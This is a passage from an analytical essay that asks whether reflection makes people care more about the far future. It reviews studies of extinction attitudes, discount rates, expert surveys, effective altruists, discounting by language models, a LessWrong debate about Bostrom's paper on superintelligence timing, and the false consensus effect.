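The percentages leave out everyone who gave an unexpected ranking, including a third of the Oxford students who saw the plain version. Counting all participants lowers the percentages, but the few sentences reminding people about the long run still roughly doubled the share who agreed with Parfit, from 19% to 39% in the British sample and from 16% to 33% in the American one.

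Most participants must already have known that extinction is permanent. The reminder probably changed which facts they had in mind, though some may not have realised that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its members. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people gave their first answers partly because they didn't consider long-term consequences, and that these answers shouldn't necessarily count as their well-considered views. They suggest that more people might find extinction uniquely bad if they reflected more carefully.

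That is a reasonable reading, but the reminder drew attention to only one side of the question. Another group could have read a paragraph about the more than six billion people the smaller catastrophe would kill, and been asked to remember what each death means to a family. Agreement with Parfit might then have fallen below 23%, since it generally rose in the zebra and sterility versions, where participants had fewer human deaths to think about. Both paragraphs would have drawn attention to something true and important, so we would need a reason to call one reflection and the other a distraction.

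Among participants who read the reminder, half of the British and three-fifths of the Americans still thought that the first 80% of deaths made the greater difference. Some may have held a person-affecting view, on which the absence of future people isn't a loss to anyone. Others may have expected future people to have fairly miserable lives.

The optimistic version had the largest effect, but it changed the facts as well as drawing attention to them. Suppose a man expects the next thousand years to bring as much war and misery as the last thousand, and so doesn't consider an empty world much of a loss. When a researcher guarantees him a future without war, he changes his answer. His values may be the same, since he would always have wanted such a future. Schubert and colleagues separately surveyed 183 Americans, who on average expected the future to be only slightly better than the present.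 Those who expected a better future thought extinction was worse. The 77% is therefore the share of people who would regret losing a future that few of them expect.

The sterility version is close to Scheffler's infertility scenario. In it, 53% of the British participants and 71% of the Americans thought that the difference between no catastrophe and 80% sterility was greater than the difference between 80% and 100% sterility. We might expect the opposite if people depend on later generations as much as Scheffler believes. But this doesn't refute him, since participants were comparing outcomes, not saying how they would live after learning that humanity was ending.

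None of the versions asked participants to reason for more than a few minutes. Two experiments in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) required more work from participants. They are among the five studies in which Americans and Chinese people called preventing human extinction a priority, though not the highest one.

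In one experiment, 1,000 Americans said how likely extinction would have to be this century for its prevention to deserve the very highest priority. Half of them first answered the same question about a disaster that would kill everyone in a city of a million. This comparison clearly lowered the threshold for extinction, from a median of 20% to 9.5%, but it had no clear effect on participants' priorities when they then divided limited resources between preventing extinction and current needs such as healthcare and education. On a scale from −3 (strongly favour current needs) to +3 (strongly favour preventing extinction), the averages were 0.54 without the comparison and 0.64 with it, a difference that could easily be chance.

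In the other experiment, some of the 568 American participants spent 10 to 15 minutes learning to multiply the probability of a disaster by the harm it would do. Of those trained, 85% got at least two of three practice problems right. They were then told to use the method when they thought about extinction. On the same scale, trained participants averaged −0.69 and untrained participants averaged −0.68. But the training did make extinction seem less likely. The median estimate of its chance this century was 5% among trained participants and 12% among the others, so more of the trained participants thought extinction was too unlikely to be the top priority.

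Coleman and colleagues consider three possible explanations. People may have struggled to apply the method to something as unusual as extinction. They may already have been weighing probability and harm, in which case the lesson would have taught them nothing new. Or their priorities may be relatively fixed.

But the priorities don't look very fixed when we compare the two experiments. Participants given no comparison or training averaged 0.54 in January 2023 and −0.68 in March, though both groups were Americans recruited through the same website and answered much the same question. That gap is about twelve times as large as the effect of thinking about the city. One difference is that the March participants had just estimated how likely extinction was, while the January participants did this only at the end. If small changes in question order can move answers this far, neither average is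 much evidence of what people would think after long reflection. Both experiments also asked about extinction this century, which would kill many of the participants or their children.

### Speaking for people who come later

People can also reflect by taking on someone else's role. The Japanese research programme Future Design asks people to speak on behalf of generations that don't exist yet. In a laboratory game that the economist Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues described in 2017, groups of three chose between a larger sum of money to share, which left less for the next group, and a smaller one, which left the next group's money intact. Groups in which one member was assigned to negotiate for later groups chose the smaller sum considerably more often.

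This choice cost the players real money, which is rare in studies of concern for future generations. But the later "generations" were other participants who were already alive, so a player could be fair to them without caring about anyone who will live in a hundred years.

The negotiators may also have been doing what the experimenter asked, without caring about the interests they represented. One way to test this would be to have former negotiators play another round as themselves. If they still took less money for the sake of later groups, the role would have had a lasting effect on them.

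Later trials moved from the laboratory into local government. In the town of Yahaba, for example, some residents planned local policy as if they were living there several decades later, while others planned from the present. That is much further ahead than most households plan, but many of the residents' children will still be alive then. The role also determines whose interests residents represent, so they can practise working towards a distant outcome without having decided that they want it. People briefly take on the same role when they write a letter from the year 2500, one of the exercises that didn't detectably increase donations.

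### Deliberating in groups

Citizens' panels give people more time and information. The organisers usually choose members of the public by lottery, adjust the selection so the panel resembles the population, and pay them to attend several days of expert talks and small-group discussion. Members hear competing views and have to answer each other's objections, so a panel comes closer than a reminder in an online survey to what philosophers mean by reflection.

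Researchers can measure the members' concern for future generations before and after the meetings. If it rises, the arguments may have changed their minds, or the cause may have been something else, such as a drought that filled the news that month. People who agree to spend four weekends on climate policy are also likely to be more open to long-term thinking than those who decline. A fair comparison would use people who accepted the invitation but lost the lottery for places, and would survey them on the same dates as the members.

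Many panels start from a goal chosen by someone else. In 2020, Climate Assembly UK considered how the country should reach net zero emissions by 2050. Its members debated flying, heating and diet, but they didn't have to decide how much people in 2300 matter compared with people today. Concern for future generations might well rise during such a programme, because the speakers all assume that the future is worth protecting.

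Psychologists have long known that discussion also tends to push people who lean the same way further in that direction. A panel whose members care somewhat about later centuries could end up caring a great deal, while a panel of people like Joan might agree that the harbour deserves all the money. Both panels could have listened carefully and argued well. Hubin's two voters reasoned their way to opposite extremes, which shows how this could happen even without pressure to conform.

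### How long the changes last

The experiments with extinction reminders and expected value training, and the online and laboratory studies of waiting, all measured effects within a single session. The customers in Bukavu had several days to use their coupons, but each coupon recorded only one decision. None of these experiments can show whether participants changed their minds or only thought about the future briefly. Research on how much people change without any intervention gives some idea of which is more likely.

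The psychologist Kris Kirby measured people's discount rates twice, about a year apart, and reported in 2009 that they were fairly stable. People who discounted more steeply than others the first time mostly did so again. He asked about modest sums of money and delays of weeks or months. Arrondel and Masson's surveys of French households found stable time preferences from 2007 to 2020, which suggests that this stability can last much longer.

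This makes it unlikely that a ten-minute exercise would permanently change someone's time preferences. People have many occasions in a year to imagine a holiday or sleep on a decision, and if each one made them more patient for good, their discount rates would fall substantially. But stability over an ordinary year doesn't show that rates would resist deliberate reflection, because few people spend any of that year examining how much the future should matter to them. A stable ranking also doesn't rule out a general change, since the ranking would stay the same if every participant's discount rate halved between two interviews.

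Life goals also tend to persist. The psychologist Olivia Atherton and colleagues followed a group of American students from college to midlife and asked how much they cared about goals such as wealth, family, religion and politics. Those who cared more than their classmates about a goal usually still did decades later, although most goals became less important on average.

Someone who adopts a very long-term goal might therefore keep it for decades. But people who have held a goal since adolescence have had years to form friendships, habits and perhaps a career that help sustain it, whereas someone who has just adopted a goal after reading a paragraph in a survey has none of these supports. The broad categories can also hide a change in time horizon. A woman may rate politics as very important at both twenty and forty, even though she has shifted from planning for the next century to trying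 to win the next local election.

A brief change of mind can have lasting effects if the person makes a commitment before it fades. After a lecture, for example, she might set up a monthly donation to a seed bank and never look at the payment again. Five years later, her bank statements would still show regular support for the distant future, even if she had lost interest within a week.

### An experiment that could tell attention from values

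Nearly all the prompts in these experiments promote concern for the future, make the future pleasant to think about, or require people to defend it. Such prompts would move people in the same direction whether they revealed settled values or only directed attention. To distinguish these two explanations, researchers would need to give people arguments on both sides, plenty of time, real stakes, and a long gap before the last measurement.

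Suppose researchers recruit 4,000 adults and divide them at random into four groups of 1,000. Everyone spends twenty hours over three months reading and discussing assigned material. One group studies the best arguments for giving priority to the distant future. Another studies the best arguments for putting living people, family and existing commitments first. The "both sides" group studies all of these arguments, written by people who believe them. Half of its members start with the arguments for the distant future, and the other half start with the opposing arguments. The last group studies the history of music.

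If the courses only direct attention, the people who studied the distant future and those who studied the present should move apart, then drift back together after the courses end. The "both sides" group should end up roughly where it began, or lean towards whichever arguments it read last. If that group instead moved towards the distant future regardless of which side it read first, and stayed there, that would be better evidence that people's values have a long horizon after reflection.

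The researchers could measure goals by asking each participant to decide in advance how much of $500 to keep, how much to give to people in need now, and how much to put into a project that can't benefit anyone before 2150. If the researchers carry out the decisions of one participant in twenty, drawn at random, the payments total $100,000, and everyone still has a reason to take the choice seriously. Participants should also estimate the project's chance of success. Otherwise the researchers couldn't distinguish people who don't care about the far future from people who care but expect most long-term projects to fail.

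The groups need to be large because very long-term goals are probably rare. If one adult in a hundred has such a goal, about 10 people in a music group of 1,000 will have one. Finding 30 in the "both sides" group would be hard to explain by chance, but finding 20 could well be chance. With 100 people per group, as in many laboratory experiments, even a tripling would mean only three people instead of one, which could also easily be chance.

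Two years later, a survey company with no visible link to the courses could offer everyone the same choice again. Participants who had set up regular gifts would have to actively renew them, so that nobody counted as committed just because they forgot to cancel. The researchers should report how many people gained a very long-term goal and how many lost one. If 30 people in a group gained such a goal and 25 lost one, the total would rise by only five, and reporting only the total would hide most of the effect of reflection.

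## Whether abler and more practised reasoners look further ahead

The convergence claim is about perfectly rational agents. Researchers have none to study, but they can study people who reason better than most or who have spent years thinking about time and value. If good reasoning led every agent to a very long time horizon, these people should be more patient than average and differ less from each other. The claim could still be true if they aren't, because even the best human reasoners may fall far short of perfect rationality. Greater patience and agreement could also have other explanations.

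### Intelligence and patience

More intelligent people tend to be a little more patient. In *Delay discounting and intelligence*, Shamosh and Gray (2008) combined 24 studies and found an average correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and patience, on a scale where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one. If both traits follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two people picked at random will also be the more patient about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no link. Someone who scores higher than 98% of people on an intelligence test will, on average, be more patient than about 68% of people.

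With a correlation of this size, people with the same intelligence score still differ in patience about 97% as much as people in general do. That figure is an average over all levels of ability, so the most able people could be unusually alike in patience. To find out, researchers would need to report how much patience varies among the most able people, as well as their average patience.

Yeh, Myerson and Green (2020) point out in *Delay discounting, cognitive ability, and personality* that more than half of the studies in the meta-analysis were of children. They analysed data on 1,206 adults aged 22 to 37, who chose between smaller sums of imaginary money today and either $200 or $40,000 after delays of a month to ten years. General intelligence correlated with patience at 0.21 for the $200 reward and 0.25 for the $40,000 reward, much as in the earlier studies.

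Some of the link between ability and patience reflects people's circumstances. *Why wait?* (2026) notes that people with little money tend to discount more steeply than the affluent. Someone behind with the rent has a good reason to take $150 now rather than wait for more. When Yeh and colleagues allowed for income and education, the average correlation between patience and the tests linked to it fell from 0.18 to 0.12. At 0.12, the better scorer of two random people is the more patient one about 54% of the time. This adjustment may remove too much, since ability can help people earn more, and savings can make it easier to wait. But that effect would come from better finances, not from realising that later outcomes matter more than people had thought.

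After the adjustment, vocabulary had the strongest correlation with patience (0.18 and 0.19). The correlations were only 0.12 and 0.13 for Raven's matrices, a set of pattern puzzles that comes closer to testing pure reasoning. If reasoning itself made people patient, we might expect the puzzles to predict patience at least as well as vocabulary does. Vocabulary partly reflects what people have read and how they grew up, which two broad questions about income and education can't fully measure.

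Understanding the task can make an impatient person look patient. Suppose Amir wants to spend as much as he can tonight, and a researcher offers him $150 now or $200 in a year. If he can borrow at 10%, he should choose the $200, borrow $180 against it, and repay $198 when the money arrives. That gives him $30 more to spend tonight than taking the $150 would. A less numerate person with the same desires might take the $150, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that this person was less patient than Amir.

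Trust can have a similar effect, because waiting makes sense only if the researcher will pay. In a study of German adults that used real payments, the economists Thomas Dohmen, Armin Falk and colleagues still found that people with higher cognitive ability were more patient, after allowing for income and education. In their later Global Preference Survey of 76 countries, patience was also linked to ability in mathematics, though participants rated their own ability. The link between ability and patience is therefore probably real but small.

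The link between reasoning ability and patience also concerns people's own money over a few months or years. A mathematician who waits ten years for $40,000 may not care about people who will be alive in 2400.

### Economists and philosophers who study discounting

Specialists in discounting have thought directly about later centuries. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) wrote to 627 economists who had published on the subject and asked them to advise an imaginary international organisation on public projects that would affect later generations, including what rate of pure time preference it should use over more than a hundred years. In *Philosophers and Economists Can Agree on the Intergenerational Discount Rate*, Nesje, Drupp and colleagues sent the same questions to 46 philosophers, and 29 took part.

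| Recommended rate of pure time preference | Economists | Philosophers |
|---|---|---|
| Number who gave a figure | 180 | 14 |
| Mean | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Median | 0.5% | 0% |
| Most common answer | 0% | 0% |
| Share who chose exactly 0% | 25% | 64% |

Zero was the most popular answer in both groups, and 38% of the economists chose a rate no higher than 0.1%. But the economists' recommendations ran up to 8%, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Drupp and colleagues say they can't confirm a claim by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change that experts broadly agree on a rate at or near zero. The philosophers also disagreed, though a larger share of them chose zero. If nine of the 14 chose zero and the mean was 0.9%, the other five averaged about 2.5%.

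These differences matter much more for the distant future than for the next century. At the economists' median of 0.5%, people a century from now get 61% of the weight they would get at a rate of zero, and people a thousand years from now get only 0.7%. Two experts who chose 0% and 0.5% could therefore agree fairly well about the grandchildren of today's children but differ by a factor of about 150 in the weight they give people a thousand years from now.

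Some of the disagreement may be about risk. Among experts who favoured a positive rate, the most common reason was the chance that humanity won't survive to enjoy the benefits. One economist suggested about 0.2% a year for catastrophic risk. This is also Ruth's reason for discounting, and it means the survey may understate how many specialists think lateness alone doesn't matter.

Others had reasons that more thought about risk wouldn't remove. One philosopher argued that we may, and often must, give greater weight to those nearer and dearer to us, and cited the Confucian idea of a love that differs between generations. One economist wanted to defer somewhat to people's own time preferences. Such an economist might recommend a 2% rate because the public is impatient, even if she would choose zero herself.

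The specialists' answers can't be fairly compared with the far higher average of 33% a year from experiments on individuals, because the experiments measured choices about people's own rewards, while Drupp and colleagues asked what a public body should do for other people. Even estimates of ordinary people's impatience depend on the method. *The Paradox of Doom* notes that macroeconomic models typically use rates of around 5%. A fairer test would ask members of the public the survey's question after explaining the terms.

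An older survey allows a rough comparison between specialists and other economists. In 2001, Weitzman reported the interest rates that more than 2,000 economists thought appropriate for evaluating climate policy. These are overall discount rates, not rates of pure time preference. Drupp and colleagues set them beside their own respondents' recommendations:

| Recommended overall discount rate | Weitzman's economists | Specialists in discounting |
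|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0% | 2.3% |
| Median | 3% | 2% |
| Range | −3% to 27% | 0% to 10% |

The specialists recommended lower rates that varied less, as the convergence claim would predict. But a survey of 2,000 people is likely to include more extreme answers than one of under 200, and Weitzman asked a different question more than a decade earlier. People who care about later generations may also be more likely to study discounting, in which case their concern didn't come from studying it.

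Agreement about the overall rate can also hide disagreement about values. The mean recommendation was 2.3% among philosophers too, and all but one of the 11 philosophers who gave an acceptable range included 2% in it. In the Ramsey equation, r = δ + ηg, the philosophers' medians for pure time preference, η and growth give

0 + 1.3 × 1.5% ≈ 2.0%

and the economists' give

0.5% + 1.0 × 1.6% = 2.1%

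Few respondents seem to have reached their answers with this formula alone, but it shows how someone who counts all generations equally can agree on policy with someone who doesn't. The published version of the philosophers' survey is titled *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*.

None of these recommendations is a personal goal. A philosopher can advise a government to use a rate of zero and still spend his whole salary on himself.

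### Effective altruists

Effective altruists come closer to combining argument with action. They try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can, and many donate a lot of their income or choose careers for that purpose. They also argue at length about the far future. If these arguments persuade careful listeners, members of the movement should become more interested in later centuries the longer they stay.

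Some evidence suggests that abler and more practised reasoners do look further ahead. The movement regularly surveys its members and has asked whether they changed which cause they consider most important. Those who changed moved from global poverty to long-term causes, such as preventing human extinction, more often than the reverse. This is better evidence than a single lecture or reminder can provide, because many of these people had years to think and some changed careers as a result.

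But a survey of current members leaves out anyone who left. Estimates of how many people drop out vary widely, partly because leaving the movement is hard to distinguish from becoming less active. Loosely involved people leave more often than deeply involved ones. Suppose 1,000 people join, of whom 300 put the far future first and 700 put global poverty first. Nobody changes their mind, but within five years 20% of the first group and 50% of the second have left, perhaps because the talks are mostly about extinction. Of the 590 who remain, 240 put the far future first, so that group's share has risen from 30% to 41%.

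Asking people how their views have changed avoids part of this problem, because it doesn't count someone who held the same view all along. It still misses members who left because they had become less concerned about the far future. New members can also shift the average member's priorities without anyone in the movement changing their mind. For example, if the movement becomes known for its work on AI, it will attract people who already worry about AI.

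Members who do change their minds may be responding to something besides the arguments. Suppose Hana joins because she wants to prevent malaria. Most of the people she admires and her two closest friends work on extinction risks, and then an organisation offers her a job in that field. She might have found the arguments convincing anyway, but she had other reasons to accept them. A member surrounded by malaria researchers might have read the same essays and still given priority to malaria.

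A change of cause may not involve a longer time horizon. Someone who moves from malaria to AI safety may mainly want to protect her own children, like the taxpayer who supports asteroid defence.

Researchers could separate persuasion from selection by surveying everyone who attends an introductory course, including those who never come back, before it starts and again five years later. They could also compare people whose local groups emphasised poverty with people whose groups emphasised the far future. If both sets of people shifted their concern towards later centuries, social influence would be a weaker explanation. But most people who choose to attend such a course presumably care about strangers already, so the results would show little about Otto or anyone else who starts without that concern.

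### Discounting in language models

Researchers can also compare language models, which vary enormously in ability, by asking them all the same questions. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues had models choose between $1,000 now and amounts from $500 to $30,000 arriving one to sixty months later. From these choices they estimated what later sum each model valued as much as $1,000 now. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve. Larger models' answers tended to fit hyperbolic curves better and exponential curves worse, though the main analysis excluded models whose answers didn't form a consistent curve.

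Mazeika and colleagues infer that larger models give considerable weight to the future, because a hyperbolic curve flattens out at long delays. But a hyperbolic curve can fall steeply before it flattens. A hyperbolic discounter who values money half as much after a one-week delay would value a payment five years away at about 0.4% of its immediate worth, while an exponential discounter with a rate of 5% a year would value it at 78%. The questions also covered delays of no more than five years, so they don't show how the models would weigh outcomes in later centuries.

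This trend does not fit the convergence claim well, since hyperbolic discounting is the kind of discounting that leads Nina to reverse her plans. If greater ability made models more consistent, we would expect their answers to move towards an exponential curve. A simpler explanation is that larger models are better at reproducing patterns in human writing, and human choices often fit a hyperbolic curve.

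Studies disagree about whether language models are more patient than people. *LLM economicus?* (2024) tested delays from a month to fifty years and found that every model discounted more steeply than humans. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) used a standard set of 27 questions and found discounting three to eight times less steep than in humans. The two studies used different models and different questions, so the contrast doesn't show that models have become more patient over time. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found no orderly pattern of discounting in most of the models it tested, including several designed to reason before answering.

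Even the more patient results don't imply a very long horizon. With the hyperbolic formula

A / (1 + kD)

where *D* is the delay in days, the human comparison figure of *k* = 0.013 halves a reward's value after about 77 days. A model that discounts eight times less steeply would take about 615 days. If its curve continued unchanged for a century, an outcome that far away would keep less than 2% of its weight.

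Rios-Sialer and colleagues also had two models write out their reasoning before they chose, which is roughly how a model thinks for longer. The smaller model became less patient and the larger one more patient. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the result doesn't support the idea that more reasoning always lengthens an agent's horizon.

More capable models were better at choosing the option that fit a given deadline, which is a different skill from choosing a long horizon. In 960 investment questions, 30 models chose between $20,000 in six months and a much larger sum in ten years. Some questions set a deadline of one to five years, so that only the smaller sum could arrive in time. On those questions, the small model that Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied most closely still picked the larger sum about half the time, mainly because of the order in which the options appeared.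 Only leading commercial models, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4, chose the smaller sum at least 95% of the time.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues found similar evidence in an experiment on the small model. They adjusted its internal activity while it was answering, without retraining it, and could make either long-term or short-term answers more likely. The strongest useful adjustment multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4, while larger ones made the output worse. They call this evidence suggestive. It is consistent with the view that an agent's time preference can change while its other abilities stay much the same.

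All of these answers are weak evidence about rational agents in general, because the models learned from human text. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) reproduces a conversation in which a user asked a model why it had switched from a smaller, earlier payment to a later one of 20 cents. The model replied that it had no use for money and had estimated where a typical person would switch. Models' explanations of their own answers can be wrong, but this one is plausible, because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of impatient people can imitate them without being impatient.

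Training can also give a model opinions about the far future. *Story Imprinting* (2026) investigates how AI assistants absorb traits from human characters they resemble, and it measures, among other things, whether an assistant's answers favour longtermism. This measure covers a range of opinions, including the view that longtermist policies are democratically legitimate. An assistant could express that view without choosing a distant benefit over a nearer one. If a model's support for longtermism came from the characters in its training text, the model would not have reached that position independently.

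Artificial agents that learn by trial and error, without any human text, would avoid this problem. But their designers usually choose how much later rewards count by setting a discount factor before training starts. If a robot learns to walk with a factor of 0.99 per step, a reward 1,000 steps away has only 0.004% of its full weight, and the factor stays at 0.99 however well the robot learns to walk.

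## Crediting others with one's own reflective values

Nobody knows how far into the future most people's concerns would reach after long, fair reflection, because nobody has run an experiment that could show it. People who argue about policy make claims about it anyway, and they can easily project their own values by assuming, without evidence, that everyone else would end up agreeing with them.

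### A dispute about what living people want

In February 2026 the philosopher Nick Bostrom posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper on when to launch AI systems that far surpass human abilities. It considers only the interests of people who already exist. In its simplest model, these people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, because it would let doctors reverse ageing. Launching it therefore raises their life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below

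1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

In other models in the paper, developers can wait while safety improves, and in some of these the best delay is several years. Bostrom said in the discussion below the paper that he was working out what one moral perspective implies, and that he wouldn't endorse that perspective as his view all things considered.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected that existing people care about the future of humanity as well as their own lives. He pointed out that governments plan decades ahead when they set climate rules, and that they intend nuclear waste policies to work for hundreds of years. He also predicted that almost any elected politician would be horrified by a world in which nobody could have children, even if everyone now alive stayed happy. He granted that governments don't weigh future people equally with present ones, but he thinks policy looks short-sighted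 because the future is hard to predict, not because governments don't care about it.

These examples are weaker evidence than Habryka wants. Many of today's children will be alive when most climate targets come due, and governments have near-term reasons to promise that buried waste will stay safe. The politicians' horror would be better evidence, since nobody alive would suffer in that world. But Habryka was predicting what they would say, and a politician who hated the thought of humanity ending might still refuse to spend much on preventing it.

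Bostrom replied that governments don't follow any single moral view, but that "benefit current citizens" describes them less badly than "benefit all possible future people equally". They spend much less on nuclear waste and climate change than on amenities for the present population. He added that they may even harm later generations on balance, by borrowing to pay for present consumption. His comparison is probably right, but it leaves out the positions in between, including the moderate concern that Habryka had in mind. The point about borrowing is also incomplete, because later generations inherit roads, vaccines and scientific knowledge as well as debt.

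A third commenter, Matthew Barnett, who argues for faster AI development, asked how anyone could test the claim that people have a strong concern for humanity's long-term future. He thought nearly every available measure counted against it. People discount the future steeply in studies of personal finance, they are having fewer children, and their political debates are mostly about people alive today. Emissions keep rising despite decades of concern about the climate. He also cited the study in which only about a fifth of people found extinction uniquely bad, and noted that few moral philosophers endorse longtermism.

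Much of this evidence has other explanations. A couple may stop at one child because they can't afford a bigger flat, and a driver may keep his car because one person giving up driving would hardly affect the climate. The discounting studies concern people's own money. The extinction figure comes from the plainest version of the question, and it roughly doubled when people were briefly reminded about the long run.

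Habryka and Barnett could agree on all these facts, because they set different standards for strong concern. Habryka contrasts people who mind the end of humanity with people who are indifferent to it. Barnett accepts that most people have some concern, but says that to count as strong, it would have to outweigh their interest in whether they get Alzheimer's disease or whether their parents die. Someone who would pay a tenth of her income to prevent extinction in 2300, but wouldn't let her mother die to prevent it, has strong concern by Habryka's standard but not by Barnett's.

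Barnett also asked how we could know what people would ultimately value on reflection. This is a good question to put to Habryka, but it applies equally to Barnett's own evidence, because a household's spending doesn't show what its members would want after a year of thinking about the far future.

Another commenter, Jan Kulveit, complained that Bostrom's calculation counts how long and how well people live but leaves out what they want for the world, such as a good life for their children. If such wishes count, each person who wants humanity to survive adds a reason for caution, even on a view that gives no weight to people who don't exist yet. Bostrom agreed that people have such wishes, but noted that they can also favor speed. A mother may want developers to wait for her children's sake, while a son with a dying father may want them to hurry.

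### What people would choose with clearer options

An earlier LessWrong post, *Humanity isn't remotely longtermist*, takes a position close to Barnett's but draws a different lesson. According to the post, people barely care about possibilities even twenty years away, so anyone who wants to warn them about AI should talk about the near term. Its main evidence is that people who begin by saying that advanced AI wouldn't kill anyone often turn out, in conversation, to mean that they don't expect it in their lifetimes.

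Twenty years is too short as a general limit, since many people save for pensions and take out thirty-year mortgages. The conversations may also reflect doubts about forecasts, because a person can dismiss a prediction about 2060 and still care what happens then.

One reader replied that we should ask what people would do if they had more tangible options and had thought through the trade-offs, rather than look at their surface preferences. He thought people ignore what happens in twenty years because they don't see how their choices affect it. If someone could show them a marvellous future and explain how it depended on them, he expected that their existing preferences would probably lead them to take a longer view. The post's author largely agreed that vivid and tangible futures would make people care more.

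The reply combines two kinds of help that should be kept separate. Suppose Leon ignores his town's flood plan for 2060 because he thinks the council has already decided. If a neighbour corrects his mistake by showing him that the vote is tied, and he rushes to the meeting, he must have cared about 2060 all along. But if she shows him a film about the happy people of 2400, she chooses what he sees. Someone else could show him a film about the children in the local hospital, and he might give them his money instead.

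The same reader thought that if people can't get the chance to see their options clearly, those who act for them should still follow what they would prefer with more context. Lawyers and doctors sometimes have to do this for a client or patient who can't speak. But a doctor can ask the patient's family what he used to say. Someone guessing what billions of strangers would want after seeing a utopia has far less to check her guess against, so she can easily substitute what she would want herself.

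Sceptics are also tempted to credit others with their own views. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett writes that most people reject arguments about benefits a billion years away because they recognise that nobody can predict so far ahead, not merely because they are impatient or callous towards future generations. This is his own main reason for rejecting such arguments, and he cites no survey showing that most people share it. One reader asked whether the appeal to what most people think was meant to support his argument at all.

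Barnett's explanation resembles Habryka's explanation of short-sighted policy, and it weakens Barnett's case against Habryka. If people set distant effects aside because they can't predict them, their political debates could focus only on people alive today even though they care a good deal about later generations.

### Treating oneself as a sample

Psychologists call a simpler form of this habit the false consensus effect. People who hold an opinion tend to think it is more common than people who don't hold it do. In 1977, Lee Ross and colleagues gave 320 students short stories that ended in a choice. In one, a man asks a shopper about a supermarket, then reveals that he has filmed her praise and wants permission to use it in an advertisement. Students said what they would do and guessed how many of their peers would do the same. Across four such stories, students who chose the first option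 guessed on average that 66% of their peers would choose it, while those who chose the second guessed that 49% would choose the first.

A much larger replication of the supermarket story, with 7,205 participants, found a wider gap. People who chose the first option guessed that 69% of others would choose it, and everyone else guessed 43%.

The gap doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. As the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued in 1989, a person's own opinion is evidence about other people's, because she is one of them. Suppose Ada has no idea how common an opinion is, so that every percentage seems equally likely to her. If *k* of the *n* people she has heard from hold the opinion, counting herself, her best estimate of its share is

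(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Someone whose only evidence is her own opinion should guess that two-thirds of people hold that opinion if she holds it, and one-third if she doesn't. This 33-point gap is wider than the 26-point gap in the replication.

Her own opinion should count for much less once she has heard from others. If she has asked 98 other people and half of them hold the opinion, her estimate of how common it is should be 50.5% if she holds it too and 49.5% if she doesn't. People don't seem to adjust this much. The psychologists Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement reported in 1994 that participants still leaned towards their own answers after learning how others had answered.

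The formula also assumes that Ada has heard from a fair sample of people. Suppose she works for a charity that tries to prevent human extinction. She and nine colleagues have read the main arguments about the far future, and nine of the ten now have a very long-term goal. She would estimate that 10/12, or 83%, of people would acquire such a goal by reading the same arguments. Ben teaches at a village school, and only one of the ten people in his reading group acquired such a goal, so he would estimate 2/12, or 17%. If the true share is a third, Ada's estimate is much too high and Ben's is too low, although both used the same formula.

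### Expecting others to come round

People seem to project their own views more when they think about future opinion. Rogers, Moore and Norton (2017), in *The Belief in a Favorable Future*, asked 254 Americans what they thought about nine topics, from abortion to soft drinks, and how they expected opinion to change over the next one to twenty years. On every topic, most people expected opinion to move toward their own view. The share was 90% on whether humans are warming the climate, 81% on abortion and 64% on whether basketball would gain fans.

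The two sides of a dispute can't both be right about this. Opinion on abortion, for example, can't become both stricter and more permissive. But participants took some account of actual trends. Among those who wanted abortion to be harder to obtain, 47% expected more Americans to favour easier access.

In a second study, 602 people estimated support for Donald Trump among the survey's participants. His supporters guessed that 49% supported him, and his opponents guessed 37%. When predicting support a year later, supporters guessed 57% and opponents 29%, so the gap grew from 12 points to 28. Paying people for accurate forecasts didn't remove the pattern, although people also tended to predict whatever would earn them a bigger bonus.

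Rogers and colleagues attribute the larger gap to people thinking that they simply see the facts, and so expecting those who disagree to discover the truth in time. Consistent with this, the tendency was strongest for views that people considered objective. It should therefore be common among philosophers who think temporal neutrality is plainly correct and among critics who think longtermism is plainly confused.

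None of these studies asked what people would value after reflection, but someone who says that others would agree with her if they thought harder is making a similar prediction. When a longtermist says this, her prediction is harder to disprove than a Trump supporter's, which a poll next year can show to be wrong. If people go on disagreeing with her, she can always say that they haven't thought hard enough yet.

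People also see their own values in someone else's true self, the person he is "deep down". In work published in 2014, the psychologists George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe told participants about a Christian man who believes that homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to other men. Liberals were more likely than conservatives to see his attraction as part of his true self, and conservatives were more likely to see his belief that way. Nothing in the story settles which group was right, but their answers show that two people can attribute opposite deep values to the same man.

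People may also read their own values into someone else's conflict about the far future. Suppose Tom tells his friends that people in the year 3000 matter as much as anyone, then spends his savings on his daughter's wedding. A longtermist might think that Tom's words express his real values and that he spent the money out of habit. Someone who puts family first might think that the wedding shows what Tom really values and that he didn't mean what he said. Each could then predict that Tom would agree with them after reflection, without having learned anything from Tom about how he would resolve the conflict.

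### Extrapolating what everyone would want

In 2004, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very powerful AI system should act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. The system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agreed, and hold back where they conflicted or where the prediction was too uncertain. Yudkowsky meant this procedure to keep a small group from imposing its own values on everyone else.

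The easiest case involves a mistake about a fact. Yudkowsky imagines Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B helps Fred by giving him box B. Fred would agree as soon as he looked inside, so nobody has to guess at his deeper values.

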